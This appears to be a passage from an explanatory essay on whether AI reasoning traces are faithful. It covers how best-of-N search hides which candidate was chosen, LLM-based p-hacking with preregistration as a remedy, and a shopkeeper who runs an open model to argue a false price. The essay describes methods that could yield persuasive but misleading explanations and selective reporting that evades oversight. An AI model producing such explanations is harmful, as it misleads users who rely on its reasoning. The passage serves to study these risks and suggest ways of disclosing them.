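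Yamaguchi states that this dependence doesn't prove faithfulness, and warns that people could misuse the method to produce "more persuasive but misleading explanations". No experiment has tested this warning on readers, but there is some reason to take it seriously, because contradictions are among the flaws readers notice most often. A method that removes mismatches between reasoning and answer also removes a clue that something is wrong. The effect is probably small for simple questions, since the model's answer failed to follow correct reasoning in only 33 of 1,201 cases before the method was applied.

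### What search keeps out of sight

All these tests examine a single line of reasoning, but search produces many and shows the user one, so the tests can miss why that one was selected. In the best-of-4 search on the coat problem, the winning shortcut may be a faithful account of how the model reached $68 in that sample. But the customer received the answer $68 instead of $66 because the scorer rated the shortcut higher, which the explanation doesn't mention.

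No experiment has yet measured how much leaving out the number of attempts misleads readers, but a simple calculation suggests that the number can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the verifier has a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and half the problems are harder ones that the user can't tell apart from the easier ones. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, the answer is wrong 21 per cent of the time. If it rejects nine attempts and accepts the tenth, the answer is wrong 59 per cent of the time, because the problem is probably one of the harder ones. The two explanations might look equally good, so the user would need to know the number of attempts to see that the second is more likely to be wrong.

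The closest evidence comes from statistics, where researchers have long worried about colleagues who try many analyses and report the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) studies a version of this in which a researcher keeps changing a model's prompt or settings until it produces the desired finding. Readers can't distinguish that finding from a real discovery, and rerunning the reported prompt may reproduce it, since the researcher chose the prompt because it produced that finding.

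They propose that researchers publish the full procedure in advance and then run it on the next suitable model released, which nobody could have tested beforehand. They tried this with 20 models and two questions where there was no real effect to find. One question was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. About 73 per cent of the settings that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next. This protects a planned study, but it doesn't help someone who wants an answer before another model is released.

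None of these works proposes that a search system should tell users how many candidates it tried, though this would be easy because the program already has the number. For the coat, the system could report that it wrote four solutions, that two gave $68, one $66 and one $60.50, and that a trained scorer chose among them. The disagreement alone would give the customer a reason to check. The count without the answers would be less informative, since a large number might mean that the problem was hard or just that the system was allowed to try many candidates.

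Relying on people to volunteer this information would probably fail. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) notes that, by default, AI-assisted analysis leaves no auditable record of discarded attempts. It also cites a survey of 5.2 million papers, in which only 0.1 per cent of those published after 2023 disclosed any use of AI, although 70 per cent of the journals had a disclosure policy. The rate of compliance is unknown because many of the papers may not have involved AI, but it is hard to believe that so few did. A record that the search program writes automatically would be more dependable.

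These tools help users who want the truth. A developer can plant hints to find out which influences a model tends to leave out of its explanations, and a search company can show users how much the candidates disagreed. But a faithful explanation can still be wrong, and the available detectors are least reliable in those cases, so users also need a way to check the answer itself.

If the shopkeeper who wants to collect an extra two dollars uses a model that reasons faithfully, its trace may show that he asked for an argument that the price is $68. But he is the one who reads the trace. He can delete it, along with the forty-nine explanations that worked less well, and show his customer only the one that worked best. A company that hosts the model could read the trace and refuse to help him, but not if he runs an open model on his own computer.
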